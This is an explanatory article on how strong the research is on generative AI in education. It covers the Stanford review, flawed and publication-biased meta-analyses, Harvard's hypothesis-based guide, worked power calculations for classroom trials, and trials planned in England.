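The review included only about one in six of the new trials and quasi-experiments. The reviewers based their criteria on those of the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's programme for judging education studies. They also checked papers for relevance, so some rejected papers may have been sound studies of other topics.

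The screening may have excluded some good papers, as Walker and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini rejected 104 papers. If five of those should have been included, the reviewers would have kept 37 new papers instead of 32. They could estimate how many they missed by reading a random sample of the rejected papers.

They also rely heavily on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals publish them. This lets them include recent work, but computer scientists use the site much more than education researchers do. That may be one reason the number of papers measuring science and technology outcomes, including programming, rose from three to 16. The reviewers suggest that the rise reflects the many studies done outside schools. To find papers they had missed, the reviewers asked several AI models for suggestions.

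Few of the new studies took place in schools. Of the 28 on tools that students use, 18 involved only university students or other adults, and just five took place in American schools. Results from adults paid to spend an hour online may not hold for a class of twelve-year-olds.

The June cutoff excludes the Aila trial, which the EEF published in October. Including it would have strengthened the finding on planning time but not changed the conclusions about learning.

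The Walton Family Foundation, the Overdeck Family Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the review. Google researchers also ran or helped to run at least three of the 52 studies. Susanna Loeb, one of the reviewers, is an author of the Tutor CoPilot trial, whose results are among the most encouraging of the 52. Despite these connections, the review's conclusions do not promote AI tutors.

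### Why meta-analyses find large benefits

The conference paper *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* is one of the more optimistic reviews. It combined 56 studies and reported an average benefit of 0.692 standard deviations, which would move an average student ahead of about 75% of the class. But the outcomes included motivation and anxiety as well as academic performance, and the studies were small, averaging 93 students each.

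On 2 November 2026, Education Week reported that a new review had found such meta-analyses "fatally flawed" (Sawchuk, 2026, *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*). The review appears to be an audit by Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana. A week earlier, *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) described how O'Neill examined 14 of the 39 meta-analyses in its title. Other researchers had cited those 14 more than 3,000 times.

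Some of the underlying studies made comparisons that strongly favored AI. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better on a test than students who had no study sessions. The extra teaching alone could explain the result. In another, students who chatted with a bot said they felt less anxious, but this does not measure learning.

O'Neill also found impossible statistics and invented references. Some studies cited papers on generative AI supposedly published before the public had access to the technology. He said readers could have caught some of the errors just by looking at the studies' abstracts.

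Lawson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about two meta-analyses of ChatGPT. *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, an NEPC blog post by Ben Williamson of Edinburgh University, says that in most of the underlying studies, the groups with and without ChatGPT did not get comparable teaching. A Nature journal published one of the meta-analyses in May 2025 and retracted it almost a year later, after two Norwegian scholars complained. By then, hundreds of papers had cited it.

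Even when studies are sound, their average result may mean little if they tested very different things. An average across essay comments, maths tutors and chatbots for nurses doesn't describe any tool that a school could buy. Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, compared averaging such studies to asking whether maths education works, when the answer depends on how people teach the maths.

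The choice of test can also make a harmful tool look helpful. A meta-analysis that used the practice marks from the Turkish maths trial would show a large gain for the plain chatbot, even though the chatbot lowered exam marks. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary on recent meta-analyses, identifies the choice of outcome measures as a key weakness of the field.

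### How unpublished studies distort an average

Publication bias arises when studies with good results are more likely to be published than those with disappointing ones. O'Neill found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits.

Suppose, for example, that AI improves students' learning by 0.2 SD, and many researchers test it with 25 students in each group. Chance has a large effect on studies this small, so only about one in ten will find a statistically significant gain. Those studies will have overestimated the effect, with an average of about 0.7 SD. If journals published only those studies, a meta-analyst could do every calculation correctly and still report more than three times the true effect.

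Journals do publish some studies without significant gains, but the example is close to what František Bartoš and colleagues found in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which combined 1,840 results from the studies in 67 meta-analyses. When they adjusted for publication bias, the average gain fell by about two-thirds, to 0.196 SD, and the plausible range for the average was zero to 0.323 SD.

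The effects also varied widely from study to study. Bartoš and colleagues calculated that the effect in a new study could be anywhere from 1.5 SD worse to 1.9 SD better, so the average is almost useless for predicting what a particular tool will do. The adjusted figure is uncertain too, because any correction depends on assumptions about which results are missing.

Justin Reich of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said in a webinar that all the meta-analyses are flawed. His claim goes further than O'Neill's audit, which covered 14 of the 39. The larger analysis makes it likely that the problems are widespread, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help students, and Bartoš and colleagues still think it plausible that AI helps. O'Neill is now doing his own meta-analysis, and Barshay reports that its results look much less favourable than those of the papers he audited.

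### What Harvard's 5,000 papers are

Two days after the Stanford review came out, Education Week reported on what sounded like far more evidence in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026). Anyone comparing the two headlines might wonder why Stanford found only 52 studies.

The counts differ mainly because they include different kinds of research. The Compass Collaborative, a new project at Harvard's Graduate School of Education, built a library of more than 5,000 papers, but much of it is research on how people learn and develop, written by members of the school or drawn from their reading lists. The rest is early research on AI in education. According to the project's *AI Guidance by Age*, every entry in the guide is based on the established research on learning.

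A teacher chooses an age range and an area of development, such as numeracy at ages six to eight. The guide then describes what children are learning at that stage and how AI might help or hinder it. AI summarised the relevant papers, research assistants wrote the entries, and faculty members or researchers with doctorates reviewed them.

The Harvard team calls each entry a hypothesis rather than a firm finding, so "show" in the headline is too strong. The team argues that settled evidence on AI and child development may take a decade or more, but schools have to decide now. The graduate school's dean, Nonie Lesaux, made the same point at the launch, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Graduate School of Education Launches Initiative To Guide AI Use* (2026).

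An advantage of this approach is that knowledge about how children learn doesn't go out of date when a company releases a new model. For instance, psychologists knew long before ChatGPT that making practice harder can help people remember more, even though it feels less effective. A teacher who knew this would expect the result of the English note-taking trial, where students preferred the chatbot but learned less from it.

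But a well-founded hypothesis can still be wrong about a particular tool, and it can't show how large an effect is. The library also reflects one school's interests more than a systematic search would. Harvard's guide is useful for deciding what to try or avoid, and the Stanford review for finding out what happened when people tried it.

### Why learning is harder to detect than time

Before a trial starts, researchers can work out the smallest effect that it would probably detect. If they randomly assign teachers to have an AI tool or not, and then test the teachers' students, that effect in standard deviations is about:

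**2.8 × √[(1 − R²) / (P(1 − P)J) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)]**

- J is the number of teachers.
- P is the share of those teachers who get the tool.
- n is the number of students tested per teacher.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of the variation in scores that lies between different teachers' classes, as opposed to between students in the same class.
- R² is the share of the variation that students' earlier scores explain.
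- The number 2.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

Take an illustrative trial with 200 teachers, half of whom get the tool, and 15 students each. Assume that 15% of the variation lies between classes, so ρ is 0.15. If the researchers have no earlier scores, R² is zero and the calculation goes like this:

1. P(1 − P)J is 0.5 × 0.5 × 200, or 50.
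2. ρ + (1 − ρ)/n is 0.15 + 0.85/15, or about 0.207.
3. 0.207 divided by 50 is about 0.0041, and its square root is about 0.064.
4. 2.8 × 0.064 is about 0.18 SD.

If earlier scores explain half the variation, the smallest detectable effect falls to about 0.13 SD. Real trials will differ, but these values are not unusually pessimistic. The Turkish trial of a teaching tool was about this size and probably less precise, because it randomised whole departments.

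Testing more students per teacher hardly helps a study detect smaller effects. Testing 30 students per teacher instead of 15 lowers the smallest detectable effect only from 0.18 to 0.17 standard deviations, because students in the same class share a teacher and many other influences. Doubling the number of teachers instead would lower it to 0.13.

The same formula works for preparation time. Each teacher has only one figure for time, so n and the term in step 2 both equal one. With 200 teachers and no earlier measurements, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.4 SD. This is more than twice the figure for test scores, so time is easier to study only because AI affects it much more.

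Suppose teachers' weekly preparation time has a standard deviation (SD) of 60 minutes and a tool saves 25 minutes a week. That is a little over 0.4 SD, so the trial would probably detect it. If each teacher spends all 25 minutes on extra teaching, students who normally have five hours of lessons a week get about 8% more. If a year of lessons normally raises scores by 0.4 SD and the extra minutes work just as well, students gain an extra 0.03 SD or so in a year. Researchers would need about 3,600 teachers to have a good chance of detecting that gain, even after adjusting for students' earlier scores.

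These figures are also invented, and a tool that improved every lesson could have a larger effect. Low use makes an effect even harder to detect. If only a third of the teachers use the tool and the others gain nothing from it, the average effect falls to a third of its size, and the trial needs nine times as many teachers to detect it.

So a trial can find clear time savings but no significant change in learning, even if students learned slightly more or slightly less.

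The Stanford review has the same problem, because Walker and colleagues describe which studies found significant gains and which didn't, without calculating an average. They cite four studies, with 50, 97, 105 and 124 participants, that found no immediate learning benefit from AI over ordinary materials or practice websites. If each study divided its participants evenly between groups and made no adjustment for earlier scores, it was likely to detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 to 0.8 SD. All four could easily have missed a gain as large as the one in Sierra Leone. The much larger American trial of an AI maths tutor is better evidence that a tool made little difference, although it tested only one lesson's practice.

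### Old models in new trials

Trials also take so long that the tools have usually changed before the results come out. In the Türkiye trial, which ran in spring 2025, teachers used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. The researchers released their paper in June 2026, and the Stanford review included it that November, when the model was two and a half years old.

Studies often test older AI models. In ten of their summaries of the new papers, Walker and colleagues specify which version of GPT the researchers used. Six of those studies used GPT-4o, two used the older GPT-4, and only two used GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The reviewers edited their own text with help from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are far more advanced than nearly all the models in the trials.

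Some of the delay is unavoidable. Researchers have to recruit schools, wait for a suitable term, and then wait another year if they want to test what students still remember by then. They also usually want everyone to use the same version of a tool throughout the study.

Newer models could change some of the results. They make fewer mistakes, so teachers may need less time to correct worksheets, and students are less likely to get a wrong explanation. They are also better at drawing diagrams, one of ChatGPT's weaknesses in the English trial.

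But better output may not help students learn if they only copy it, if teachers stop thinking their lessons through, or if most students rarely use the tool, as happened in the Khan Academy trial.

Results that depended on a model's mistakes will therefore probably become outdated sooner than those that depended on what students and teachers did. Bartoš and colleagues found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023, but the studies are so unreliable that this is only weak evidence that better AI makes no difference.

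Reviewers can shorten the delay a little by updating their reviews regularly. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) plan to do this with their "living" meta-analysis of generative AI in maths. The first version combined 15 studies and found an average gain of 0.31 SD. Regular updates can't make up for missing or badly designed studies, however.

Stanford SCALE argues in a brief that schools can't rely only on studies of particular products, because the products keep changing. Trials that test a way of using AI, such as having students attempt a problem before they see an explanation, should stay useful for longer.

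### Studies under way

Several new trials take that approach. In June 2026 the Education Endowment Foundation invited researchers to apply to its fund of up to £2.5 million, which it had announced in *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*. The main subject is cognitive offloading, or handing thinking over to AI. In its invitation to tender, the charity asks which kinds of thinking students should keep doing themselves and which AI could support.

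The EEF has since announced three randomised trials in English secondary schools, planned for spring and summer 2027:

| Who will run it | What pupils will do | How researchers will test learning | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verian | Year 9 pupils will do maths homework with Gemini's Guided Learning or their usual support for six weeks | A test in class | Up to 51 |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Year 10 pupils will revise science with guided AI, standard AI or no AI | An unaided test one to two weeks later | Up to 63 |
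| University of Leeds and partners | Year 9 pupils will learn biology with or without AI | Tests of learning, including one about three weeks later | Up to 20 |

The second trial should be particularly useful because it will compare guided AI with both ordinary AI and no AI. The third will also test how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI.

These trials could still miss modest gains. Suppose the homework trial randomly assigned 51 whole schools and tested 50 pupils in each, with the same values of ρ and R² as in the second calculation above. It would probably detect only effects of about 0.23 SD or more, which is a lot to expect from six weeks of homework. Assigning classes or pupils within schools would make the trial more sensitive, but pupils might then share the tool.

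For teachers, the nearest equivalent is a trial of Microsoft Copilot in colleges for 16- to 19-year-olds, described in EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*. From February to May 2027, some subject departments will get a short guide to planning with Copilot, while others will plan as usual and may use any AI tool, so the trial will test the guide more than the AI. Teachers will record their planning time in weekly diaries, and the researchers will ask about half of them to submit lesson materials. The researchers will also observe some lessons, a method that neither of the earlier English planning trials relied on for its main results. They do not plan to test what students learn.

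The charity is also helping the government test educational technology in schools and colleges, and a three-year grant of $2.4 million from Google.org will pay for guidance on AI and trials of new approaches, according to EEF's *Grant from Google.org to support the effective use of generative AI*. In Denmark, Guido Makransky of the University of Copenhagen has a grant of 13 million kroner to study when generative AI supports or undermines learning, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Generative AI in Education* (2025).

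None of the three trials in England that measure learning will give teachers a planning tool and then test their pupils. The Colombian researchers are doing that, but the teachers in their study also got extensive training. Walker and colleagues plan their next full review for spring 2027, which is too early to include results from any of the new trials in England.
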